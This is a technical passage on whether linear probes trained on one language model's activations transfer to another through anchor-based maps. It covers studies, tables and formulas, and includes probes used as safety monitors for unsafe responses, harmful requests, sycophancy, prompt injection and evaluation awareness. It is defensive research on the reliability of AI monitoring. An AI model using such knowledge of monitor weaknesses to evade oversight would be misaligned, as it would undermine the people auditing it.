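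The absence of a representation is the hardest conclusion to support, because researchers can rule out only the alternatives they have tested. They can, however, state how large an effect they could have detected. With 200 examples in each class and a single layer chosen in advance, the standard error of an AUROC at chance is about 0.03. If the probe scores 0.50, its true AUROC on those inputs is unlikely to be above about 0.56. With 20 examples in each class, that limit rises to about 0.68, which is higher than some scores reported as evidence of evaluation awareness.

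## Moving a trained probe into another model

Retraining the truth probe on a model of width 2,304 requires fitting 2,304 weights to 1,116 labelled statements. Researchers use the second model's labels only to score a frozen probe, so the probe can succeed only if the two models organise the property in compatible ways.

Researchers relate the two models using unlabelled texts called anchors. They can fit a map from one activation space to the other, or describe every input by its distances to the anchors and train the probe on those distances.

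### Folding a probe into a map

Suppose a researcher runs n anchors through both models and stores the centred activations in matrices X (first model) and Y (second model). The map from the second model's activations to the first's is a matrix M that minimises ‖X − YM‖_F. The usual methods differ in which matrices they allow as M.

| Method | Formula for M | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX | Any linear map, but needs more anchors than coordinates |
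| Ridge regression | (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹YᵀX | Any linear map, with a penalty on large entries |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX | Only rotations and reflections |

An affine stitch is a linear map plus a constant shift, which researchers often fit by gradient descent.

The first model's probe scores an activation h as w · (h − μ). Let g be an activation from the second model and ν the second model's average. The map turns g − ν into Mᵀ(g − ν), an estimate of the first model's centred activation for the same input. The probe's score is then

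w · Mᵀ(g − ν) = (Mw) · (g − ν)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the second model, with weights Mw. If the first model has width 4,096 and the second 2,304, M has 2,304 rows and 4,096 columns, so Mw has 2,304 weights, one for each dimension of the second model's activations. After this step, the researcher no longer has to run the first model.

With least squares, the new weights are

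Mw = (YᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀ(Xw)

Xw is the list of scores that the original probe gives the anchors, so the folded probe is the same one a researcher would get by training a least-squares probe on the second model to predict those scores. If the anchors are true and false statements, the original probe in effect labels them, and the test is not much stricter than retraining. The test is stricter if the anchors are general text, or if the map can only rotate, because one rotation has to fit every direction at once. Rotations may also work better in practice. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) found that more flexible maps fit the anchors better but transferred probes less well.

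The anchors also have to vary in the property being probed. Suppose the first model's activations are (3 × topic, truth) and the second's are (truth, 3 × topic), where topic and truth are each +1 or −1. The truth probe on the first model is w = (0, 1). With all four combinations as anchors, least squares and Procrustes both find the map that swaps the two numbers, which gives the correct probe, (1, 0). If every anchor is a true statement, centring removes truth from both sets of activations. Ridge regression then gives a probe with weights (0, 0), so every statement gets the same score. Procrustes matches the topic directions but can't determine the sign of the truth direction, so the AUROC could be 1 or 0.

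### Stitches within a model family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine stitches between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. They trained one map up, T↑(h) = hP↑ + b↑, and one map down, T↓(g) = gP↓ + b↓, to minimise

‖T↑(h) − g‖² + ‖T↓(g) − h‖² + ‖T↓(T↑(h)) − h‖² + ‖T↑(T↓(g)) − g‖²

The last two terms encourage each map to undo the other. The training data were unlabeled activations from 180,000 web documents. Each chosen layer of the smaller model was paired with the layer of the larger model that had the highest SVCCA score with it.

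Each stitch was tested by running the first part of one model, mapping its activations into the other model, and running the rest of that model. The table shows the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Models and stitched layers | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller model first, then larger | Larger model first, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (3) and Pythia-160M (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
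| GPT-2 small (6) and medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B (20) and Gemma-2-9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Only some of these losses are close to those of the original models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as close. When Gemma-2-9B receives stitched activations from the smaller model, its loss rises by 0.92, so the probability it assigns to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average. All six combined models do worse than the model that supplies their final layers. Five also do clearly worse than either model alone, while the sixth, GPT-2 medium with stitched activations, does about as well as GPT-2 small alone.

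A map between models has to preserve much less information for a probe to work than for next-token prediction. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight two-way classification tasks, then applied them to Pythia-160M's activations after mapping those activations into the smaller model's space. The transferred probes had similar average accuracy to probes trained directly on Pythia-160M.

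They also transferred probes that use between 1 and 50 entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. These worked reasonably well on most datasets, but poorly on those involving code and different languages. Retraining the probes on the same entries restored their accuracy, so the mapped activations still contained the information. The web documents used to fit the stitch were probably mostly English prose, with too little variation between languages to map the relevant directions accurately. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that steering vectors for a language transferred better when the language was more common in that text.

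This is evidence about model size more than about independent training, because the models in each pair share a tokenizer and come from the same family. Chen and colleagues leave other families to future work.

### Maps between models from different developers

*Ventriloquist LLMs* tests affine maps between independently trained models, including text-embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Cohere. An embedding model turns each text into a single vector. The study trains a linear classifier on one model's vectors, freezes it, and applies it to another model's vectors after mapping them into the first model's space. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on OpenAI's vectors and applied to those of Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

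| Dataset | Chance | OpenAI's own vectors | Qwen, map fitted on the task's texts | Qwen, map fitted on unrelated text | Qwen, unrelated text plus 128 task texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 17% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 58.4% | 83.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 25% | 92.6% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 89.2% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 7% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 66.7% | 95.8% |

With a map fitted on the task's own training texts, the classifier loses less than one point of accuracy. The map is fitted without labels, but the classifier has already learned to sort those same texts, so the map can reproduce its scores on them. When the map is fitted on unrelated Wikipedia articles and film reviews, accuracy drops by 13 to 38 points. On a fourth dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a map fitted on unrelated text worked for this pair of models but lowered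 accuracy by 19 points for another pair.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* concludes that the relation between two models' output spaces is largely independent of the task. The table supports the weaker conclusion that a general map carries over much of the information, but that fitting the map on the probe's own dataset makes the transfer look better.

The study also reports that linear maps work only at the last one or two layers, but its test provides little evidence about whether a middle-layer truth probe would transfer. The study mapped activations between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at several depths and decoded them through the other model's output head, the component that turns last-layer activations into token probabilities. Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions was 0 percent at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers, and 58 or 70 percent at the end, depending on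 the direction of the mapping. Because an output head is trained to read only the last layer, even a perfect map between middle layers could score 0 on this test.

### Describing inputs by their distances to anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the same k anchors through both models.
2. In the first model, replace each input's activation with a list of k numbers, its distances to the k anchors.
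3. Train the probe on these lists, using the first model's labels.
4. In the second model, compute each input's distances to the same anchors and apply the probe unchanged.

Bakker and Louizos measure distance by the angle between two activations:

s(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's activations preserves the angles between them, but stretching them in one direction can change those angles. For example, an input at (1, 1) is 45 degrees from an anchor at (1, 0). Tripling the second coordinate moves the input to (1, 3), which is 72 degrees from the anchor. A property can therefore be perfectly decodable in both models even when the angles differ too much for the probe to transfer.

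Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, so they didn't have to match layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 131,072 numbers, and measuring its angle to each of 300 anchors reduces it to 300 numbers. Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for question answering and mathematics and 600 for safety monitoring, all drawn from the task's training data.

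They tested transfer between every pair of models in a pool. For question answering and safety, the pool contained two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral-7B. For mathematics, it contained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. On the question datasets, the probe predicted which of two answers was correct, using activations from just before the model answered. For safety, it predicted whether the classifier Llama Guard would label the model's response unsafe. For mathematics, it predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer would be correct.

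The table shows the AUROC of a probe trained on the target model's own distances and of probes transferred from other models. Retention is the transferred probe's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the target-trained probe's AUROC minus 0.5. For each target, the last two columns use only the probe that transferred best from the other models in the pool.

| Dataset | Trained on target | Transferred, average | Retention | Transferred, chosen source | Retention |
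|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.994 | 0.992 | 100% | 0.993 | 100% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.962 | 0.959 | 99% | 0.962 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.891 | 0.725 | 58% | 0.731 | 59% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.949 | 0.811 | 69% | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.875 | 0.816 | 84% | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 79% | 0.780 | 88% |

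Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85 percent of their above-chance AUROC on average within each type of task, but only when the source is selected. Selecting it requires labelled data from several other models, but not the target's labels. Without this selection, average retention on the two safety datasets is about 77 percent.

AUROC also understates the loss for a monitor that has to keep false alarms low. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, target-trained probes caught 82 percent of unsafe BeaverTails responses, while transferred probes caught 55 percent on average and 64 percent with a chosen source.

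A comparison using raw activations shows how much the anchors contribute. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a probe trained on one runs on the other without conversion. Across the question-answering tasks, these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.480, compared with 0.940 for probes on anchor distances. Individual raw transfers ranged from about 0.20 to 0.70. An arbitrary direction can align with a strongly encoded property by chance, either positively or negatively, so one successful raw transfer would prove little.

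Bakker and Louizos also hid which anchor was which and tried to match 600 anchors across models using only the distances between anchors. They recovered 20.7 percent of the matches, compared with 0.16 percent by chance. This is direct evidence that the models arrange the same texts in similar ways. Recovery was lower between model families, at 10.3 percent on BeaverTails and 5.3 percent on Toxic-chat.

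### When transfer fails but the property is decodable

The drop on TruthfulQA is largest when the target is Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other five models averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on that model, slightly worse than chance, even though a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well. Llama-3.2-3B accounts for only part of the overall drop, since the average AUROC for the other five targets is still only about 0.78.

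Transfer failed more clearly on GPT-OSS-20B, which was outside the mathematics pool. Transferred probes for correct solutions scored 0.524 on it, while a probe trained on its own labels scored about 0.785. But question-answering probes transferred to the same model with an average AUROC of 0.944, so the failure is specific to the task and not a general incompatibility between GPT-OSS-20B and the other models. GPT-OSS-20B is the only model in that comparison that routes each token through a subset of specialised subnetworks, which Bakker and Louizos suggest may have contributed to the failure.

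A low score from a frozen probe cannot show that the target model lacks a property, so researchers should always train a new probe on the target model as well.

The correlation between probe transfer and model accuracy also raises doubts about what the successful probes detect. Across 36 combinations of target model and question dataset, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy on the questions and the AUROC of transferred probes was 0.976. Bakker and Louizos take this to mean that transfer is less reliable for weak models, but one would also expect this correlation if the transferred probes mostly detect the answer the model is about to give. Such a probe would have an AUROC close to the model's accuracy, or somewhat higher if it also detected the model's confidence.

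| Dataset | Average accuracy of the models | AUROC of transferred probes for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 95.8% | 0.992 |
| MMLU | 87.4% | 0.959 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.8% | 0.725 |

Probes for the model's own choice of answer transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 or more, so the models share a representation of it. Llama-3.2-3B chose the correct answer only 55.8 percent of the time on TruthfulQA, which would explain why probes for the correct answer did so badly there. Scoring the transferred probes only on questions the target model gets wrong would test this explanation, because a probe that detects the chosen answer would do much worse than chance on them.

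The same explanation fits an experiment with three sizes of Llama model on MMLU. Rows are the models the probe was trained on, and columns are the models it was tested on.

| | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Trained on 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Trained on 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the smallest model scores far higher on the largest model than on the model it was trained on. A transferred probe's score therefore depends heavily on how well the target model performs the task. A researcher who tested transfer only from the 1B model to the 70B model would miss that it fails in the other direction.

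### What can transfer besides the property

When a frozen probe is moved to another model, it keeps any shortcuts it learned, and the choice of anchors can make such shortcuts more likely. Anchors from the same dataset as the test inputs share their format, vocabulary and topics, so a probe can use an input's distance to anchors of a certain style as a cue.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoided part of this problem by drawing 300 anchors from 15 general benchmarks instead of from the task. They transferred probes for ten properties between Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma models, holding out each family in turn. The average AUROC was 0.95 on held-out models from the first four families and 0.74 on Gemma-2. But for several properties, the positive and negative examples came from different datasets. The table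 shows the average AUROC for the four families other than Gemma.

| Property | Positive examples | Negative examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic online comments | News articles | 1.00 |
| Factual questions | Knowledge tests | Opinion surveys | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic word problems | Non-mathematical exam questions | 1.00 |
| Harmful requests | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts from the same dataset | 0.95 |
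| Sentiment | Positive film-review sentences | Negative sentences from the same dataset | 0.88 |
| Emotion | Angry messages | Joyful messages from the same dataset | 0.77 |

A probe that only distinguished comments from news articles would get a perfect score for toxicity without detecting toxicity. Probes for sycophancy and two kinds of bias scored 0.96 to 1.00 even though both classes came from one dataset, so high scores don't always depend on a difference in source. Still, the lower scores for sentiment and emotion are probably a better guide to how well a property transfers when it can't be inferred from the source of the text.

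Kim and Han say the transfer needs no labelled data from the new model, but they appear to have used some to choose the layers. In each model, they chose the layer where the model's directions for the ten properties agreed best with those of the other models, and computing those directions takes labelled examples.

The safety results of Bakker and Louizos have a related limitation, because Llama Guard assigns the labels by reading the prompt and response, so a text classifier can in principle predict them perfectly. Successful transfer shows that two models encode similar features of unsafe text, but not that they share an internal signal of harmful intent, which an auditor might hope to find.

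Models also share geometry unrelated to meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on natural sentences, lists of real words and lists of invented words. Similarity was highest for natural sentences, but it was 0.38 for real words and still 0.31 for invented ones. A probe may therefore transfer partly because both models encode features such as spelling, length or position.

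Changing the dataset along with the model makes shortcuts less useful. Bakker and Louizos did this with the question-answering probes and got an average AUROC of 0.831, but the questions kept the same multiple-choice format. Probes moved between SciQ and MMLU lost almost no performance, while those moved from either dataset to TruthfulQA scored about 0.75. A safety probe trained on BeaverTails scored only 0.643 on another model's Toxic-chat responses.

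A text-only baseline on the same split is still necessary, as are test items on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the truth probe, this means transferring it with anchors from unrelated text and then scoring it on negated statements. Shuffling the anchors in the target model also checks the transfer itself. In the safety experiments, shuffling reduced AUROC to 0.524 on BeaverTails but only to 0.582 on Toxic-chat. The probe may still have been detecting how unusual each text was, because shuffling doesn't change an input's average distance to the anchors.

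## Whether a higher similarity score predicts that a probe will transfer

An auditor would save a lot of work if a score computed from unlabelled text could predict whether a probe will transfer. Such a score could compare the two activation spaces, as CKA does, or measure how well a map between them fits the anchors. Another kind of score compares the probes' directions, but it requires labels in both models.

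### Thirty transfers between six models

Alpman and Altun tested whether a better-fitting map transfers probes better. They used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model served as both source and target, giving 30 ordered pairs. They took the last token's activation at a relative depth of 0.6, fixed in advance, and fitted each map on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table shows median AUROCs with Procrustes maps for the 12 ordered pairs among the four Qwen and Gemma models.

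| What the probe separates | New mean-shift probe | Transferred mean-shift probe | Retention | Transferred logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 0.978 |
| Unsafe prompts and safe ones that look similar (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 0.911 |
| Hard and easy mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 0.705 |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 0.802 |

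The 18 pairs that include Llama or OLMo all match models from different families, yet their retention was almost the same, ranging from 87 percent on TruthfulQA to 99 percent on hh-rlhf.

The truth result is less secure than the others. On that task, a logistic probe trained on the target model beats the mean-shift probe, and retention is only 74 percent when measured against the logistic probe. The result also depends on the layer. At a relative depth of 0.5, the transferred truth probe's AUROC fell to 0.667 and its retention to 59 percent, while the other three tasks kept at least 96 percent.

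Mean-shift probes probably transfer better than logistic regression probes because strong directions of variation align across models more closely than weak ones, and logistic regression relies more on the weak ones. More training data can make transfer worse. For a truth probe that corrected heavily for variation within each class, going from 30 to 300 training examples raised the AUROC on its own model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on other models from 0.72 to 0.62.

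Transfer was weaker for sycophancy, where the label was whether the model changed its answer to match the user's view. The mean-shift probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.71 and the logistic probe's from 0.82 to 0.62. These labels often differ between models, so a probe can score poorly even if its direction transfers perfectly. To separate label disagreement from failed transfer, Alpman and Altun scored each source probe on its own model's activations against the target model's labels. Label disagreement accounted for 98 percent of the mean-shift probe's drop on prompts where the user's view contradicted both models' answers. It accounted for 31 percent on all 300 prompts, but that estimate is uncertain, and the test covered only four models and 32 claims.

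### Better-fitting maps transferred probes less well

Alpman and Altun also compared Procrustes with more flexible maps. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in one model's activations that the map reproduces from the other's, and by the cosine between mapped and real activations. The table shows both measures on held-out sentences, for maps fitted on 20,000 anchors. The AUROCs are for mean-shift probes on the four tasks above, across all 30 pairs.

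| Map | R² | Cosine | AUROC, 600 anchors | AUROC, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, rescaled | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 |
| Procrustes plus a neural correction | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Neural network | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| Ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge (a non-linear version) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.856 | 0.875 |

Procrustes had the worst fit but the best transfer. A whitened map, which rescales all directions to equal variance before rotating them, also fit better than Procrustes but transferred worse. With 600 anchors, its cosine was 0.68, against 0.60 for Procrustes, and its AUROC was 0.851, against 0.878. The differences in AUROC are small, but with 600 anchors the confidence intervals for all five comparisons favour Procrustes.

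A better fit can still indicate better transfer within one method, even though it can mislead when comparing methods. Increasing the number of anchors from 600 to 20,000 raised the R² of rescaled Procrustes from 0.32 to 0.41 and slightly improved transfer. R² can also change without affecting AUROC. With 20,000 anchors, multiplying the whole Procrustes map by one number raised R² from 0.23 to 0.41 but left every AUROC unchanged, because it didn't change how the probe ranked the inputs.

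The explanation Alpman and Altun propose is clearest for ridge regression. Along a direction where the anchors have singular value s, ridge multiplies the least-squares solution by

s² / (s² + λ)

This factor is close to 1 for strong directions (about 0.88 in the strongest quarter) and close to 0 for weak ones (about 0.12 in the weakest quarter). The strongest quarter contains 97.3 percent of the anchors' variance, so shrinking the rest barely affects the fit. But the target models' own truth probes have 19.6 percent of their squared length outside that quarter, and the mathematics probes have 39.6 percent.

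Shrinking a whole probe by the same factor would do no harm. The problem is that ridge shrinks some parts more than others, which turns the probe. The effect depends on the probe's signal-to-noise ratio s, the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the scores within each class follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 along both a strong and a weak direction, and the independent spreads within each class are 2 and 0.5. A probe with equal weights has s = 2/√(4 + 0.25) = 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.75. After ridge multiplies the weights by 0.88 and 0.12, s falls to 0.57 and the AUROC to 0.66.

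Whitening enlarges weak directions along with their noise, so shrinkage doesn't explain every case in which a map did worse than Procrustes.

### Probes that point in different directions

One can also compare the transferred probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the target. With 20,000 anchors, the average cosine between the two was 0.43 for Procrustes and 0.09 for ridge, and Procrustes also had the higher AUROC. But when the number of anchors for ridge rose from 600 to 20,000, the cosine fell from 0.12 to 0.09 even though the AUROC rose. The signal-to-noise ratio increased from 1.74 to 1.96, in line with the AUROC.

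In the most striking case, MATH-500, the transferred and newly trained probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, yet the transferred probe kept about 95 percent of the above-chance AUROC. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so 0.13 is small but well above chance.

Some of the disagreement comes from the method. A map fitted on 600 centred anchors covers at most 599 dimensions and loses anything outside them. The mathematics probes also had only 108 training problems, and even within one model, mean-shift probes trained on separate halves of those problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.78. The result also arises because very different directions can rank the same inputs almost identically.

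### Does fit predict which pairs of models transfer well?

Comparing maps for the same pairs of models does not show whether probes transfer better in pairs whose maps fit better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, provide some evidence on this. They fitted ridge maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 neutral texts, then transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The table gives the R² of each map from the target's activations to the source's, measured on the texts for each property.

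| Source and target | Truthfulness: R² | Retention | Sentiment: R² | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.14 | 81% | 0.24 | 89% |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.15 | 89% | 0.23 | 86% |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.16 | 83% | 0.33 | 91% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.13 | 88% | 0.28 | 91% |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.26 | 91% | 0.47 | 91% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.25 | 89% | 0.37 | 91% |

The rank correlation between fit and retention is 0.67 for truthfulness and 0.85 for sentiment. This is the best evidence here that fit has some predictive value, but it is weak because all six pairs come from three models, and Gemma is the source for the two best fits in each column. Without those two pairs, the correlation for truthfulness drops to zero, although the one for sentiment remains.

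A probe's transfer is worth testing even when the map between models fits poorly. The map from Gemma to Qwen reproduced only 13 percent of the variation on truthfulness texts, but the probe that used it kept 88 percent of its above-chance AUROC.

Retention understates these losses because AUROC changes little near its maximum. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.66. If it loses a third of that ratio, its AUROC is still 0.895, so it retains 84 percent of its original gain over chance. The transferred probes of Sadeghi and Becker kept only 65 to 79 percent of their original signal-to-noise ratio.

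Their results also give some evidence against relying on Procrustes and mean-shift probes. Procrustes did about as well as ridge in ten of the twelve transfers but clearly worse in the other two, both of which moved sentiment probes to Gemma. In Gemma-3-12B, the mean-shift probe also performed poorly without any transfer, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. A probe that corrected for variation within each class reached 0.97 or more on both. Researchers should therefore check how well a mean-shift probe works in both models before choosing it for transfer.

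### When CKA and transfer rise together

An informal experiment in 2026 was more encouraging for CKA. It compared models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 10,000 texts. Debiased CKA reached at most about 0.22 for four pairs of models from different families, though every pair scored higher than shuffled pairings. It reached 0.91 for Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are from the same family.

Transfer accuracy followed the same order. A sports news probe trained on the smaller Llama was 97 percent accurate on the larger one, compared with 98.6 percent for a new probe trained on the larger model. When the sports news probe was transferred between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, its accuracy was 71 percent. Across the same two families, a toxicity probe scored 64 percent and a sentiment probe was near chance.

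However, the experiment tested transfer on only these two pairs, which differ both in CKA and in whether the models share a family and a tokenizer. The result therefore cannot show that CKA helps predict transfer once we know whether the models share a family. The CKA of 0.91 also compares only the two Llama models' first layers, where a shared tokenizer and similar embeddings may account for most of the similarity.

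The cross-family result is much worse than that of Alpman and Altun, and several differences could explain it:

- **Model size.** The models were smaller, and transfer can be poor when the target is weak at the task.
- **Map.** Gemma and Qwen have different widths, and the experiment used Procrustes only for models of equal width. It used ridge and low-rank maps for this pair. Ridge alone can't explain the gap, because it still averaged an AUROC of 0.87 in the larger study.
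- **Layers.** The experiment chose the pair of layers with the highest CKA, which were late in both networks, instead of fixing a relative depth.
- **Tasks and scoring.** The properties were different, and the experiment reported accuracy. A transferred probe can rank inputs well but have low accuracy if its threshold is in the wrong place for the new model.

The maps may also have been faulty. Fitting the map on the news task's own texts should have made transfer easier, but it reduced cross-family accuracy to 50 percent. The result is therefore weak evidence against transfer between families.

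Other comparisons show that CKA can be low where probes transfer well. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computed CKA for 276 pairs of models. Pairs from the same family tended to score higher, but the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 scored only 0.106 on general text. Gemma models also tended to score low with other families. Yet in Sadeghi and Becker's transfers, probes moved into or out of Gemma-3-12B kept 86 to 91 percent of their above-chance AUROC, compared with 81 to 91 percent for probes moved between Llama and Qwen. The two studies used different texts and layers, so the comparison is indirect, but excluding pairs with low CKA might have ruled out these successful transfers.

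A single score for a pair of models also cannot account for differences between probes, since one may transfer and another may not. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes into Gemma-3-12B, those for correct answers averaged an AUROC of 0.936, while those for unsafe responses on BeaverTails averaged 0.630. The second figure is uncertain because the newer models gave very few unsafe responses, but GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar contrast between question answering and mathematics.

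Tests of CKA as a predictor should therefore compare many pairs of models for one property at a time. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) shows why pooling models can mislead. It tested whether similarity between languages predicts how well training in one carries over to another. CKA was a significant predictor in only two of nine conditions. Correlations between similarity and transfer ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 within individual models, but fell to −0.18 when all models were pooled.

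### Comparing probes by their scores

The MATH-500 result suggests comparing how two probes rank inputs instead of comparing their weights. Mahalanobis cosine similarity does this by weighting each direction by how much the data vary along it:

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The covariance between the two probes' scores is uᵀΣv, so MCS is the correlation between those scores across the test inputs.

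For example, suppose activations have a variance of 9 along one coordinate and 0.0001 along the other. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they look nearly opposite. Their MCS is 8.99/9.01 = 0.998, because the second coordinate hardly affects either probe's scores.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) to study how truth probes generalise from one dataset to another within a model. The model's activations had 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 100, so thousands of nearly constant coordinates could distort the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the test to more models and properties. They trained a probe on each dataset, applied it to the others, and checked how well a straight line predicted its AUROC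 on each new dataset from its similarity to the probe trained on that dataset.

| Model and datasets | R² using MCS | R² using ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

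Ying and colleagues also explain why the relationship is so close to a straight line. If the two classes are balanced and the reference probe separates them very well, then

MCS ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

where s is again the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the new data. Both AUROC and MCS rise with s and then level off, so their curves nearly cancel when plotted against each other.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | MCS | AUROC |
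|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Over most of this range, AUROC is roughly 0.5 + 0.56 × MCS. It flattens near the top because AUROC can't exceed 1.

MCS is less useful for predicting transfer than its R² suggests. In the formula, s/√(4 + s²) is exactly the correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels. When the reference probe is nearly perfect, its scores nearly match the labels, so MCS measures much the same thing as AUROC. Training the reference probe also requires labels from the new dataset, and a researcher who has those labels can calculate the AUROC directly.

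The relationship weakens in four situations that Ying and colleagues identify:

- **Mean-shift reference.** Using a mean-shift probe as the reference lowers R² from 0.98 to 0.79. This matters because mean-shift probes did best in the transfers by Alpman and Altun.
- **Wrong covariance.** Using only the variation within each class lowers R² to 0.83.
- **Poorly separated classes.** In simulations where even the best probe separates the classes weakly, the slope differs between tasks, and a single line fits all of them with an R² of only 0.67.
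- **Unbalanced classes.** Varying the balance in simulations, down to one positive example in 250, lowers R² to 0.84.

Ying and colleagues tested transfer only between datasets within one model. In principle, a researcher could extend the test to transfer between models by combining the source probe with the map, running it on the target model, and correlating its scores with those of a probe trained there. This would show whether the two mathematics probes with a cosine of 0.13 rank problems similarly. Predicting transfer without labels would require a reference from an unsupervised method, which Ying and colleagues leave to future work.

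### What to do before trying a transfer

Before a transfer, a similarity score is most useful for finding mistakes. If the calibrated CKA between two models is no higher than for shuffled inputs, the researcher may have paired the texts wrongly or taken activations from the wrong token. The score can also help narrow the choice of layers. But any score above the shuffled one, low or high, leaves open whether the probe will transfer, so the researcher still has to test it.

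A probe may also transfer better when the anchors resemble the texts it will be used on. Alpman and Altun replaced their 600 SQuAD sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and other languages. The average over the four main tasks barely changed, but for a probe that detects prompt injections (text written to hijack a model's instructions), AUROC on a new dataset rose from 0.781 to 0.887. With 5,000 SQuAD sentences, it reached only 0.849.

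Bakker and Louizos saw a similar pattern when they changed both the model and the safety dataset. Probes transferred from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat did worse than probes transferred the other way, and the texts they were tested on were further from the nearest anchors. Distance to the anchors might therefore predict failure, but two directions of transfer are too few to set a threshold.

A small labelled test in the target model is more informative than any of these scores. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, a researcher can measure an AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.04. The same labels could train a new probe. In the study by Alpman and Altun, a transferred mean-shift probe performed only as well as one trained on about 20 target labels for truthfulness, 57 for mathematics and at most 4 for XSTest.

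## Whether shared directions do the same work in each model

A successful transfer shows that a probe can read the same property from two models, but the models may not use that property to produce their answers. To find out whether they do, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes.

### Removing and adding a direction

Suppose the later layers of a model compute a score u · h from a centred activation h, and the model answers "TRUE" when the score is positive. Real layers are not linear, but this is a fair approximation for small changes to h. Ablation removes the component of h along a probe's direction w, where w has length 1. Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to h.

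Ablation: h′ = h − (w · h)w

Steering: h′ = h + αv

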